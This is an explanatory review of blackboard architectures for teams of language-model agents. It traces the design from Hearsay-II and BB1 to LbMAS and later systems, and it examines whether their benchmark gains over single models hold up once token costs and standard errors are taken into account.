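# Do teams of language-model agents that share a blackboard beat single models at comparable cost?

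## Blackboards, language-model agents and the methods they are compared with

A blackboard system is a computer program in which several specialist modules solve a problem by reading from and writing to a shared record, the blackboard, instead of sending each other messages. AI researchers invented the design in the 1970s for understanding speech. In *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, Han and Zhang (2025) replaced the specialist modules with language models, which are programs trained on a large body of text to continue whatever text they are given, and so can answer questions. They reported that their system, LbMAS, had the best average score among the methods they compared. But a system of this kind calls a model many times for each question, and the same number of calls to a single model could be used in other ways.

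### Hearsay-II

According to *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures* (Nii, 1986), the first blackboard system was Hearsay-II, which was developed between 1971 and 1976. A group at Carnegie Mellon University built it, with a vocabulary of 1,011 words, to answer spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. Speech is ambiguous at every level. One stretch of sound may be "till" or "tell", the next may be "rings" or "brings", and each choice depends on the other. No fixed order of steps suits every sentence, because the clearest word may come at the beginning, middle or end.

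*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) describes a system made up of specialist modules, a blackboard and a scheduler. Each module, or knowledge source, pairs a condition with an action. One module proposes syllables from segments of sound, another looks up words that contain those syllables, and others parse word sequences or predict which words the grammar allows next to a phrase. The blackboard holds their hypotheses on several levels, from sound segment up to phrase, each with a start time, an end time and a credibility rating from 0 to 100. Modules respond to changes on the blackboard and never call each other. For example, a new syllable satisfies the word module's condition, and that module's action joins a queue. The scheduler gives each waiting action a priority based on how credible and how long the relevant hypotheses are and on what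 the action is likely to add. It runs the action with the highest priority, which changes the blackboard, and the cycle repeats.

Erman and colleagues trace one 2.25-second spoken question through the system, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" The word module posted 90 candidate words, of which only four were correct. Another module used these candidates to build four starting points: "are" at the beginning, "and Feldman" at the end, and two wrong guesses, "eight" and "Shaw and Marvin". The grammar allowed 292 words after "are", and a check against the sound ruled out 277 of them. Of the remaining words, the incorrect "Reddy" was rated highest, at 85, while the correct "any" was rated 65. The scheduler then moved to the other end of the sentence, where "Feigenbaum" fitted well before "and Feldman". The system extended this phrase backwards through "by" to "any", then merged it with "are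 any" to form the full, correct sentence. A program that worked strictly from left to right and kept only its best guess would have gone wrong at the second word.

On 23 new test sentences from one speaker, Hearsay-II got the meaning wrong in 9 percent and at least one word wrong in 19 percent. In a separate experiment with an earlier configuration, the word-for-word error rate was 29 percent when the scheduler set priorities and 48 percent when every triggered module ran in turn. Setting priorities also cut processing time by more than half.

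Hearsay-II also had a rival at the same university, HARPY. Instead of using active modules, HARPY's builders compiled the grammar, the pronunciations and the rules for word boundaries into one network of 15,000 nodes, and a simple search looked for the path that best matched the sound. HARPY was more accurate and faster than Hearsay-II on the same tasks and test data. Erman and colleagues gave three likely reasons: HARPY's steps took so little computation that it could keep weak candidates for longer, its knowledge of word boundaries was better, and its builders had debugged and tuned it much more. Because of the last two, the result does not isolate the effect of the architecture. Still, Hearsay-II's own designers concluded from it that once someone finds a satisfactory specific method for a problem, a compiled version of that method may do as well or better, and the flexibility of a blackboard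 may no longer justify its overhead.

### Control, and the problems the design was meant for

Much of the later work concerned how to choose the next action. In 1985 Barbara Hayes-Roth, at Stanford University, proposed BB1, an architecture that treats this choice as a separate problem with its own blackboard. *Integrating Diverse Reasoning Methods in the BB1 Blackboard Control Architecture* (Johnson and Hayes-Roth, 1987) describes its cycle. The system carries out the scheduled action, which changes either the problem blackboard or the control blackboard. It then adds any newly triggered actions to its agenda, rates everything on the agenda against the current control plan, and schedules the action with the highest rating. Because some actions rewrite the control plan, the rating criteria can change from one cycle to the next.

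Their example is PROTEAN, a program that models the shape of proteins. At one point its highest-rated action was to fit two helices together, but that action could not run because one helix had no anchored position yet. A control module therefore posted a temporary priority on the control blackboard, favoring any action that would anchor that helix. A few cycles later the helix was in place, the priority lapsed, and the original action ran.

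The usual analogy for a blackboard system is a group of human experts around a real blackboard, each of whom contributes when the work so far gives her something to add. Corkill, in *Blackboard Systems* (1991), uses it to explain why the design suits ill-structured problems, for which nobody can specify the right order of steps in advance. These problems require several quite different kinds of knowledge, no single specialist can solve them alone, and the data are often too uncertain to settle the answer directly. Corkill also reports a 1989 conjecture by Lee Erman, one of the designers of Hearsay-II, that so few people used blackboards because their advantages "do not scale down to simple problems". Corkill thought experience was bearing this out. The conjecture matters for the newer systems because Han and Zhang also recommend the blackboard for problems without a well-defined workflow,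 yet they tested theirs on exam questions, most of them short.

### Tokens, agents and teams

Language models read and write text in tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. In each call, the model reads prompt tokens (the question, any instructions and any earlier text) and writes completion tokens in reply. It writes them one at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. Many recent models also produce thinking tokens, which contain intermediate reasoning, before the answer. Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, so token counts are the usual starting point for comparing costs.

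An agent is a language model that a program calls repeatedly with a given role, such as planning the solution or looking for mistakes. Some agents can also use tools, such as a calculator or a web search. A team is two or more agents, at least one of which reads what another wrote. Researchers call this a "multi-agent system". Five models that answer separately and then vote are not a team in this sense, since none of them reads the others' answers.

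Nii described a blackboard system as "a collection of intelligent agents who are gathered around a blackboard" (quoted in *Design and Analysis Tools for Concurrent Blackboard Systems*). That description also fits modern teams of language-model agents, but their members can do much more alone. Hearsay-II's syllable module contained no knowledge of grammar and could not have interpreted a sentence by itself. The agents in a modern team are often the same language model under different instructions, and each could attempt the whole question alone. A single model is therefore a serious competitor to the team.

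### One question, four methods

Researchers usually compare teams with three ways of using a single model. An invented question illustrates how the three differ: if a school buys 4 boxes of 24 pencils and gives 15 to each of 5 classes, how many are left? The answer is 96 − 75 = 21.

In a direct answer, the model writes only the final number, which takes one or two completion tokens. Without writing out the steps that lead to 21, it may well give a plausible but wrong number such as 19.

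With chain of thought, the prompt tells the model to write out its reasoning before answering. The model writes that 4 times 24 is 96, that 5 times 15 is 75, and that 96 minus 75 is 21. It can use each intermediate result as it continues, so the last step is a simple subtraction. The reply now takes a few dozen tokens. In Han and Zhang's tests on school arithmetic problems, Llama-3.1-70B got about 35 percent right with direct answers and about 95 percent right with chain of thought. Beating direct answers alone is therefore weak evidence that a team is better than a single model.

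Self-consistency repeats the chain of thought several times and takes the most common answer. The repetitions differ because the model normally picks each token with some randomness. Suppose five chains give 21, 21, 81, 21 and 11. The chain that ended in 81 subtracted 15 once instead of five times, and the one that ended in 11 took 5 times 15 to be 85. The vote returns 21 and uses about five times as many completion tokens as one chain.

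The arithmetic of voting shows when this helps. If each of five independent chains is right with probability 0.6, and all wrong chains give the same wrong answer, the majority is right with probability

10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ ≈ 0.68.

The vote is right even more often if the wrong chains give different answers, as they did with the pencils. But if each chain is right with probability only 0.4 and the wrong chains all agree, the same calculation gives 0.32, so voting does worse than a single chain. Self-consistency makes the model's most common answer more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is correct.

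In debate, several agents answer the question, read one another's answers and revise their own, for one or more rounds. Suppose three agents begin with 21, 81 and 11. In the next round, the second agent reads the first one's working, finds that each class gets 15 pencils, and changes its answer to 21. The third corrects its multiplication, and all three now agree. A vote over the first answers would have ended in a three-way tie, so reading one another's answers helped here. But if two agents begin with 81 and explain it confidently, the agent that had 21 may give up the right answer. Three agents with one round of revision make six calls to the model, and the last three calls have longer prompts because each contains the other agents' answers.

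Agents that share a blackboard can debate, as those in LbMAS do when they contradict one another, but they do not have to. They may also divide the work, with one planning and another checking. Findings about debate therefore apply to blackboards only by analogy.

### The benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a method's score is the percentage it gets right. Seven benchmarks recur in the studies of teams.

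| Benchmark | Questions | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | School, university and professional exam questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine | One of four options |
| ARC-Challenge | School science questions that simple text-search and word-matching programs got wrong | One of several options, usually four |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard for skilled non-experts even with web access | One of four options |
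| BBH date understanding | Short passages from which the reader must work out a date, such as the day after a deadline that has moved | One of up to six options |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic word problems that take a few steps, much like the one about pencils | A number, which must match the reference |
| MATH | Problems from mathematics competitions for school students | A number or expression, which must be equivalent to the reference |
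| MMLU-Pro | A harder successor to MMLU with more questions that call for reasoning | One of up to ten options |

Scoring depends only on the final answer, so a lucky guess counts as much as a sound argument. Random guessing earns about 25 percent on MMLU and about 10 percent on a ten-option question in MMLU-Pro. GPQA-Diamond is small enough that a single question is worth half a percentage point. Researchers often use samples of the larger sets to save money. Han and Zhang took 20 questions from each MMLU subject, 1,140 in all, and a standard subset of 500 problems from MATH.

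### Two different comparisons

A study may compare a team with one call to a model, or with a single model given the same resources, measured in tokens, money or time. The two comparisons can give different results. Suppose the three-agent debate scores 80 percent on a benchmark, a single chain of thought scores 75, and a vote over as many independent chains as the debate's resources allow scores 82. The debate beats the single chain by five points but scores two points lower than the vote, which uses the same resources.

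## How a blackboard system of language models solves a problem

LbMAS keeps the three parts of Hearsay-II, but its specialists and its scheduler, here called the control unit, are all language models working from written instructions. Han and Zhang give the procedure as a short algorithm:

1. The control unit reads the question, the board and a description of each agent, and returns the names of the agents that should act in this round.
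2. The program runs these agents one after another. Each agent reads the whole board, and the program adds its reply to the board before running the next agent.
3. If an agent called the decider has given a final answer, or the maximum number of rounds has passed, the cycle stops. Otherwise it returns to step 1.
4. The program extracts the solution from the board.

Han and Zhang set the maximum at four rounds.

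### The agents and the board

Before the first round, one call to a model creates experts for the question at hand. The prompt asks for one to three roles that would help most, each with a short description, and the program turns each role into an agent. Its instructions tell an expert that it need not agree with what is already on the board. Five other agents are the same for every question:

- The planner breaks a complex problem into steps but does not solve it.
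- The critic lists messages that it considers wrong and explains why.
- The conflict-resolver names agents whose messages contradict each other.
- The cleaner names useless or redundant messages, which the program then deletes.
- The decider gives the final answer if it judges that the board contains enough to settle the question.

Each of these five has a stock reply for when it has nothing to contribute, such as "no conflicts, waiting for more information". Every agent runs on either Llama-3.1-70B or Qwen-2.5-72B, and the program picks between the two at random.

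The agents keep no memory of their own, so the board is their only record of earlier work. All agents share its public space, while private spaces are for those that need to debate or check something among themselves. For example, when the conflict-resolver names two agents, they can discuss the matter in a private space, and each then writes a new message in the public space. Han and Zhang argue that having no separate memories shortens the prompts overall. However, each public message lengthens the prompt of every later call until the cleaner removes it.

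### One problem, two rounds

For example, suppose a bag holds three red and five blue marbles, and the system is asked for the probability that two marbles drawn without replacement differ in color. The model that generates experts might propose a probability teacher and a specialist in counting problems.

In the first round the board is empty, and the control unit picks the planner and both experts. The planner writes that the task is to find the chance of drawing one marble of each color. The probability teacher multiplies 3/8 by 5/7 and posts 15/56. The counting specialist reads this but works independently. It counts 28 possible pairs of marbles, 15 of which have one of each color, and gets a probability of 15/28.

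In the second round, the blackboard holds two different answers, so the control unit picks the conflict-resolver, the cleaner and the decider. The conflict-resolver names the two experts who disagree. In their private space, the probability teacher corrects its calculation, which covered only red followed by blue. Blue followed by red has the same probability, and the two add up to 15/28. Both experts post that answer publicly, the cleaner marks the old message containing 15/56 for deletion, and the decider gives 15/28 as the final answer. The cycle stops after two rounds and at least eleven model calls, compared with one call for a single chain of thought.

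### The similarity vote

Han and Zhang tested two ways of choosing the answer. One is to accept the decider's. The other is to ask all the agents for an answer once the cycle has stopped, and to give each answer a score equal to its summed similarity to the others:

V(aᵢ) = Σ sim(aᵢ, aⱼ), summed over all j other than i.

The system picks the answer with the highest score. Han and Zhang do not define sim, but the same formula appears in an earlier paper, *More Agents Is All You Need* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which describes a method that samples a model many times and votes. For multiple-choice questions, Li and colleagues measure similarity by how often an answer occurs. If five agents answer B, B, B, C and D, each B matches two others and scores 2, while C and D score 0, so the formula amounts to a majority vote. For open-ended output such as program code, they use BLEU, which measures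 how many word sequences two texts share.

Competition mathematics falls between these cases, because one number can be written in several ways. Suppose the marble question had gone to a vote and five agents had answered 15/28, 15/28, 30/56, 15/56 and 15/56. The first three answers are equal and correct. The result depends on the measure of similarity:

| Answer | Score if only identical text matches | Score if equal values match | Score by share of characters that match, position by position |
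|---|---|---|---|
| 15/28 (two agents) | 1 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 30/56 (one agent) | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 15/56 (two agents) | 1 | 1 | 2.8 |

Comparing the answers by exact text gives a tie between a right and a wrong answer, while comparing them by numerical value selects the right one. Comparing them by character similarity selects the wrong answer, 15/56, because its characters are somewhat similar to those of both other answers.

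Scores with the decider and with the vote were within 0.2 points of each other on all six benchmarks, which Han and Zhang take as a sign that the agents usually reached a consensus. But all the agents agreed on only 29.4 percent of MATH problems, compared with 52.5 percent of GPQA-Diamond questions and 89.8 percent of MMLU questions. Equivalent answers in different notation may partly explain the low MATH figure.

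### Removing one part at a time

Han and Zhang ran two ablations on LbMAS, experiments in which they removed or changed one part of the system and measured the effect. In one, they removed the control unit and told every agent to decide for itself whether to respond to the board. In the other, the cleaner marked redundant messages instead of deleting them.

| Version of LbMAS | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond | MATH |
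|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, accuracy (%) | 85.17 | 54.04 | 72.60 |
| Full system, tokens (millions) | 5.07 | 2.98 | 4.72 |
| No control unit, accuracy (%) | 85.52 | 53.53 | 72.80 |
| No control unit, tokens (millions) | 18.83 | 13.33 | 13.86 |
| Messages marked but not deleted, accuracy (%) | 84.38 | 53.53 | 71.00 |

Without the control unit, LbMAS used 2.9 to 4.5 times as many tokens, but its accuracy hardly changed. It got four more questions right out of 1,140 on MMLU, one fewer out of 198 on GPQA-Diamond and one more out of 500 on MATH. The control unit therefore saves money without improving the answers, whereas the scheduler's priorities in Hearsay-II reduced both errors and processing time.

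Keeping redundant messages on the board lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks by 0.5 to 1.6 points, or nine questions on MMLU, one on GPQA-Diamond and eight on MATH. These drops are small, and the experiment on the number of rounds suggests that chance can change scores by as much. With limits of 2, 4, 6 and 8 rounds, accuracy on MATH was 72.8, 72.6, 71.6 and 74.8 percent. MMLU and GPQA-Diamond both peaked at four rounds, and GPQA-Diamond was lowest at eight. Raising the limit from six to eight gained 3.2 points on MATH, or 16 problems, which is twice the largest drop from keeping redundant messages. But the average number of rounds rose only from 3.34 to 3.35, or about five extra rounds over all 500 problems. That can hardly explain 16 more correct answers, so most of the gain probably comes from random differences between runs.

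The same experiment shows that LbMAS usually stops early, averaging fewer than 3.5 rounds even when the limit is eight. With the standard limit of four, Han and Zhang report an average of 2.88 rounds for MMLU in both their text and their table. For GPQA-Diamond and MATH, the text gives 3.05 and 3.29, while the table gives 3.29 and 3.04, so the two values may have been swapped.

A team that mixed two models did better on MMLU and GPQA-Diamond than teams using either model alone. On MATH, however, the mixed team scored 72.8 percent, while a team of only Qwen agents scored 78.6. Han and Zhang did not test the planner, the critic, the conflict-resolver or the private spaces separately. They also did not compare the shared board with agents that keep their own memories, an experiment they list as future work. Their ablations therefore do not show whether the blackboard itself improves accuracy.

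### Who decides which agent acts

Later systems differ in how much they leave to a central agent. In *Blackboard Multi-Agent Systems for Information Discovery in Data Science*, a central agent posts requests on the board and other agents volunteer to answer them. DeLM, the system in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026), has no central agent, and its agents claim work from a queue.

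*DeALOG* (2026) is closer to Hearsay-II. Its five agents answer factual questions by writing to a shared log. Three handle tables, text and images, one drafts an answer and one checks it. Each agent has its own trigger, a rule of thumb that determines from the log whether the agent should act. A simple scheduler controls when agents run but not what they do. This arrangement could avoid the extra token use that Han and Zhang found when they removed the control unit. In their system, each agent was a language model that had to read the board just to decide whether to respond. DeALOG's triggers are separate from the model calls, so an agent with nothing to add need not use any tokens.

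### Free text or checked edits

An agent in LbMAS can write anything on the board, including a mistake that every later agent will read. *PatchBoard* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) replaces free messages with edits that a program checks. Its board is a JSON document, which stores data as text in named fields. At the start of a task, a model called the Architect sets the fields, the roles, which parts of the board each role may read or change, and which changes activate which agent. For example, a new claim might activate a verifier.

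After that, an ordinary program, the kernel, runs the system. An agent proposes an edit as a JSON Patch, a standard notation for specifying the operation, the field and the new value. The kernel checks that the notation is correct and that the agent has permission to change that field. It then applies the edit to a temporary copy of the board and checks that the result still fits the layout and any other rules for the task. If the edit passes every check, the kernel applies it to the real board. Otherwise, it rejects the edit and logs the reason.

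Zhang and colleagues tested PatchBoard on ALFWorld, a simulation in which agents carry out household tasks through text commands. In one task, the agents had to put a clean apple on the dining table. After cleaning the apple, the acting agent tried to put it down before walking to the table. The verifier flagged the move as impossible, and the system logged it and posted a hint. On the next attempt, the agent went to the table first. The task took about 40,300 tokens, including 600 for the layout and the selected views of the board.

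PatchBoard completed its task in 533 of 630 attempts, compared with 388 for Flock, a blackboard framework, and 194 for LangGraph, which passes work between agents along a fixed graph. All three used the same model and could take at most 20 steps. PatchBoard used 45,500 tokens per completed task, Flock 64,200 and LangGraph 368,300. Multiplied by the success rates, this is about 38,000 tokens per attempt for PatchBoard and 40,000 for Flock, so PatchBoard completed more tasks with nearly the same number of tokens. However, the comparison did not include a single agent, and the three systems differed in the roles they gave their agents.

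Comparing PatchBoard with two simpler boards tests its checks more closely. One board used free text, and the other used JSON but lacked PatchBoard's checks. Both completed fewer tasks than PatchBoard. Zhang and colleagues also inserted 200 faults of each of several kinds into all three systems. The first four rows of the table give the share of faults that got through, and the last row gives the share of endless loops that the system stopped.

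| Fault | Free-text board | JSON board | PatchBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed edit | 81% | 23% | 0% |
| Wrong field or type of value | 76% | 18% | 0% |
| Edit without permission | 68% | 52% | 0% |
| False claim in the correct form | 70% | 66% | 43% |
| Loop stopped | 12% | 39% | 96% |

The kernel kept out every badly formed or unauthorized edit, but it cannot check whether a well-formed claim is true. This limits how much checking edits can help on exam questions, where the usual problem is a wrong answer in the right format. On 240 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several documents, PatchBoard was about as accurate as the other systems, and Flock made the fewest unsupported claims. The large gain came in ALFWorld, where the state of the task consists of definite facts, such as where the apple is.

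### Who selects what an agent reads

In LbMAS every agent reads everything on the public board, but PatchBoard's kernel gives each agent a limited view, with the fields its role needs and summaries of longer material. In Zhang and colleagues' ablations, the two most harmful changes were removing these limited views and removing the checked edits. The smallest view they tried, 1,000 characters, gave the best combination of success and cost. *PatchOptic for Shared-State LLM Workflows with Projected Views and Verified Structured Updates* (2026) also combines restricted views with checked JSON edits.

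Reading less can also keep agents from settling on the same answer too early. In *ArcticSwarm*, Yoon, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a team of agents that search documents while a coordinating agent directs them. For each search task, the coordinator decides whether the agent may read the shared board. An agent that can't read the board can still post its findings there. The team correctly answered 82.6 percent of 830 difficult research questions from the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark. When all agents could read the board, accuracy fell to 78.8 percent, although the team used nearly as many tokens.

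Yoon and colleagues traced this loss to the first candidate answer on the board. When that candidate was wrong, teams kept it in 32.2 percent of runs with open reading and 22.3 percent with restricted reading. Restricted reading also broadened the search. The first ten searching agents found an average of 804 different passages per question, compared with 618 when everyone could read the board.

In both PatchBoard and ArcticSwarm, something other than the agent controls the agent's access to the board. In ScaleMAS, the system presented in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), each agent chooses what to read. The system has no control unit or assigned roles. Agents publish messages to a shared store, which the system creates for one task and discards afterwards. Each message contains a description of the work, its result, a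 brief explanation and references to whatever it builds on. An agent can search the store, which returns at most eight messages, or look up particular messages by number. The amount it reads at one time therefore does not grow with the number of agents writing.

The search ranks each message by the sum of two numbers. The first measures how well the message's words match the query, scaled so that the best match gets 1. The second is a citation weight, s, which starts at 0, rises to s + 0.3(1 − s) each time another message cites this one, and shrinks by 2 percent at every step of the run. Two citations in quick succession raise the weight to 0.3 and then to about 0.51. A message with a match score of 0.6 would then total about 1.11 and rank above an uncited message with a match score of 1. After 20 more steps without a citation, its weight would fall to about 0.34 and it would rank below the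 uncited message again.

With eight agents running the small model Qwen3.5-9B, adding citation weights to word matching in the search raised accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus from 40.8 to 60.0 percent. Listing the matching messages in random order did about as well as ranking them by word match.

Qi and colleagues also compared ScaleMAS with teams in which every agent receives all the others' work. At about 20 million tokens per question, eight ScaleMAS agents scored 60.0 percent on BrowseComp-Plus, while sixteen DeLM agents scored 26.0 percent. In debate, going from two agents to sixteen raised token use from 5.6 to 48.5 million per question, but accuracy stayed between 28 and 32 percent. The gaps were smaller with a stronger model, Claude-5-Sonnet. At about 3.5 million tokens per question, eight ScaleMAS agents scored 79.8 percent, eight debating agents 73.0 percent and four independent agents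 72.0 percent.

These scores count a question as solved if any agent in the group submits the right answer. This rule rewards variety, so it does not obviously favor agents that read one another's work over agents that work alone. But the percentages are not comparable with those of a team that has to settle on a single answer, as LbMAS does.

Qi and colleagues also separated the benefit of communication from that of keeping a searchable record. Four Qwen3.5-9B agents scored 55.1 percent on BrowseComp-Plus with the full system, 46.8 when each could search only its own messages and 38.0 with no store. About half the gain over independent agents came from letting each agent search its own messages, which a single agent could also do. Communication accounted for a larger share of the gain on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, where the corresponding scores were 80.0, 71.6 and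 68.0 percent.

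## What the six-benchmark test of LbMAS shows

Han and Zhang tested LbMAS on 4,579 questions from six benchmarks: 1,140 from MMLU, 1,172 from ARC-Challenge, all 198 from GPQA-Diamond, 250 on date understanding from BBH, 500 from MATH and 1,319 from GSM8K. They ran every model at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the choice of each token moderately random. They tested direct answers and chain of thought on Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B separately. In LbMAS and the other teams, they assigned each agent one of these two models at random, so that no team would benefit from a better model.

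Three of those teams follow a fixed procedure. The agents in ChatEval and MultiPersona debate, and those in Exchange-of-Thought pass their reasoning to one another. The table gives accuracy in percent, using the decider's answers for LbMAS.

| Benchmark | Chain of thought, Llama | Chain of thought, Qwen | MultiPersona | Exchange-of-Thought | ChatEval | LbMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 81.31 | 84.82 | 81.84 | 81.05 | 84.21 | 85.35 |
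| ARC-Challenge | 92.74 | 92.74 | 90.35 | 91.12 | 93.25 | 93.43 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 35.35 | 44.94 | 44.44 | 37.87 | 51.26 | 54.04 |
| BBH dates | 81.20 | 87.20 | 85.60 | 80.80 | 90.00 | 90.00 |
| MATH | 62.20 | 76.40 | 65.80 | 60.40 | 70.20 | 72.80 |
| GSM8K | 94.84 | 94.46 | 93.85 | 83.32 | 94.46 | 94.46 |
| Average | 74.60 | 80.09 | 76.98 | 72.42 | 80.56 | 81.68 |

LbMAS had the highest average score. It also scored highest on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and GPQA-Diamond, and tied with ChatEval on BBH. But single models with chain of thought did best on both mathematics benchmarks, with Qwen first on MATH and Llama first on GSM8K.

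Han and Zhang also compared LbMAS, on MATH only, with three teams that first use training problems to search for a good way to organize their agents. GPTSwarm scored 67.25 percent, AFlow 69.25 and MaAS 70.77. These scores cannot come from the same 500 problems, because 67.25 percent of 500 is not a whole number. Han and Zhang may have tested these teams on the problems left over after training. All seven teams scored lower on MATH than Qwen alone with chain of thought.

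### The average gain over chain of thought

Han and Zhang report that LbMAS beat chain of thought by 4.33 points on average, measured from the midpoint between Llama's average of 74.60 and Qwen's of 80.09. The midpoint is the expected score from picking one of the two models at random, which is how LbMAS picks a model for each agent. But anyone who can run both models can test them and use only the better one. Compared with Qwen alone, LbMAS gained 1.59 points. The reported gain of 5.02 points over the fixed teams is likewise measured from the mean of three scores. Compared with ChatEval alone, the gain is 1.12 points.

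The gain over Qwen is very uneven across benchmarks. The last column of the table is explained below.

| Benchmark | LbMAS minus Qwen with chain of thought (points) | Same difference in questions | Standard error of the difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.53 | +6 of 1,140 | 1.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | +0.69 | +8 of 1,172 | 1.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | +9.10 | +18 of 198 | 5.0 |
| BBH dates | +2.80 | +7 of 250 | 2.8 |
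| MATH | −3.60 | −18 of 500 | 2.8 |
| GSM8K | 0.00 | 0 of 1,319 | 0.9 |

Without GPQA-Diamond, the mean of the other five differences is only 0.08 points. LbMAS got 18 more questions right than Qwen on GPQA-Diamond and 18 fewer on MATH. These don't cancel out because the average weights every benchmark equally, so one GPQA-Diamond question counts as much as two and a half MATH problems. Over all 4,579 questions, LbMAS got 4,010 right and Qwen 3,989, a difference of 0.46 points. Equal weights keep the large sets of easy questions from dominating the small set of hard ones, but they also make the average depend heavily on the benchmark with the fewest questions.

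Much of the gain on GPQA-Diamond also appeared without a blackboard. ChatEval beat Qwen by 6.3 points there, compared with 9.1 for LbMAS, and it matched LbMAS on BBH. The gains on these two benchmarks may therefore come from something common to teams that exchange answers.

### Which differences could be chance

A benchmark score is an estimate, like the result of an opinion poll. Its standard error is the typical distance between the observed score and the score that the same method would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. If a method gets a proportion p of n questions right, the standard error is

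√(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error of LbMAS's score is √(0.54 × 0.46/198) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 points, on GPQA-Diamond and √(0.73 × 0.27/500) ≈ 0.020, or 2 points, on MATH. The difference between two independent scores has a larger standard error, equal to the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. On GPQA-Diamond this is √(3.5² + 3.5²) ≈ 5.0 points.

By a common rule of thumb, a difference smaller than about two standard errors could easily be due to chance. All six differences are smaller than that. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is 1.8 standard errors, the loss on MATH is 1.3 and the gain on BBH is 1.0. Even if LbMAS and Qwen were equally good on every benchmark, about a third of such six-part tests would show at least one difference as large as GPQA-Diamond's, in either direction. The average gain of 1.59 points is also less than two standard errors, since its standard error is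 about 1.1.

This calculation treats the two scores as independent, although both methods answered the same questions. Comparing the answers question by question would be more informative, because only questions that one method got right and the other got wrong help to tell the methods apart. Suppose LbMAS solved 28 GPQA-Diamond questions that Qwen missed, and Qwen solved 10 that LbMAS missed. The net gain of 18 would have a standard error of about √(28 + 10) ≈ 6.2, so it would be 2.9 standard errors and unlikely to be chance. If the counts were 58 and 40, the net gain would still be 18, but the standard error would be √98 ≈ 9.9 and the gain only 1.8 standard errors. Both cases fit the published scores. Han and Zhang report how many questions each method was the only one to solve, and LbMAS had the most, but those counts don't show how many questions LbMAS solved that Qwen missed, or the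 reverse.

Paired data can be much more precise. In a later test, *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared several teams with independent agents on the same 198 questions. The standard errors of the paired differences were between 1.1 and 2.0 points, so a nine-point gain would have been unmistakable. Part of this precision comes from averaging the independent agents' scores over many draws from a pool of answers.

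Repeated runs would also reduce the uncertainty. Han and Zhang report none, but their tests of LbMAS with different round limits and with parts removed are a rough substitute. In all of these versions, the mixed team scored between 51.0 and 54.0 percent on GPQA-Diamond, well above Qwen's 44.9, and between 71.0 and 74.8 on MATH, below Qwen's 76.4. So neither the gain nor the loss depends on one lucky or unlucky run of LbMAS, though Qwen's two scores come from a single run each.

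*Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives some indication of how much a single model's score might change from run to run. It reports scores for small trained models on 500 MATH problems with five random seeds, and their standard deviations range from 0.3 to 0.9 points. Some of the scores, such as 80.3 percent, are impossible for one pass through 500 problems. They are probably averages over several answers per problem, and a single pass would vary more. But repeated runs on the same problems should vary less than the standard error suggests, because a model almost always gets many of the problems right and almost always gets many others wrong. The loss on these 500 MATH problems is therefore probably real. A simple explanation is that about half of the agents ran on Llama, which scored 14 points lower than Qwen on MATH.

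### Teams with only one model

Han and Zhang also ran LbMAS with the same model for every agent. These runs give a cleaner comparison because the team and the single model differ only in method. The table gives the team's score minus the same model's score with chain of thought, in points.

| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | GPQA-Diamond | BBH dates | MATH | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
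| Qwen only | −0.70 | +1.37 | +2.53 | +0.40 | +2.20 | +1.59 | +1.2 |
| Llama only | −0.09 | −1.02 | +15.15 | +8.80 | −3.80 | −2.27 | +2.8 |

With Qwen, the board raised accuracy on both mathematics benchmarks, by 11 problems (0.8 standard errors) on MATH and 21 problems (1.9 standard errors) on GSM8K. With Llama, the board lowered accuracy on both. Llama's loss of 30 problems (2.4 standard errors) on GSM8K is less likely to be chance than any of Qwen's gains. Han and Zhang attribute the contrast to Llama's weaker mathematics. That explanation is plausible for MATH, but Llama alone did slightly better than Qwen alone on GSM8K, so it is unclear why a board would help Qwen and hurt Llama there.

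The gain on GPQA-Diamond shrinks from 9.1 points to 2.5, or five questions, with Qwen on both sides, but is 15.2 points, or 30 questions, with Llama on both sides. The Llama gain is the largest difference in the whole test and, at 3.1 standard errors, the least likely to be chance. But Llama's baseline is strange, because writing out its reasoning did not help it on these graduate-level science questions. It scored 35.35 percent with chain of thought and 36.86 percent with direct answers.

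### The developers' own scores

Scores that Meta and the Qwen team published for the same two models help check the baselines. Meta's scores are in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), except for the GPQA-Diamond score, which is from a model card on NVIDIA's *llama 3 3 70b instruct* page. Qwen's are in the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024).

| Model and benchmark | Han and Zhang, chain of thought | Developer |
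|---|---|---|
| Llama, MMLU | 81.31 | 86.0 |
| Llama, ARC-Challenge | 92.74 | 94.8 |
| Llama, GPQA-Diamond | 35.35 | 48.0 |
| Llama, MATH | 62.20 | 68.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 94.84 | 95.1 |
| Qwen, GPQA | 44.94 | 49.0 |
| Qwen, MATH | 76.40 | 83.1 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 94.46 | 95.8 |

The baselines are lower than the developers' scores in all eight rows. Developers have a reason to look for prompts that suit their models, and the test conditions also differ. Meta put eight worked examples in its prompts for GSM8K and none in those for the other benchmarks. On MATH, Meta scored answers with algebra software, which can recognize equal expressions in different notation, while Han and Zhang describe matching each answer with the reference. They also used only a sample of 500 MATH problems. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* gives a score for "GPQA" without specifying the Diamond subset.

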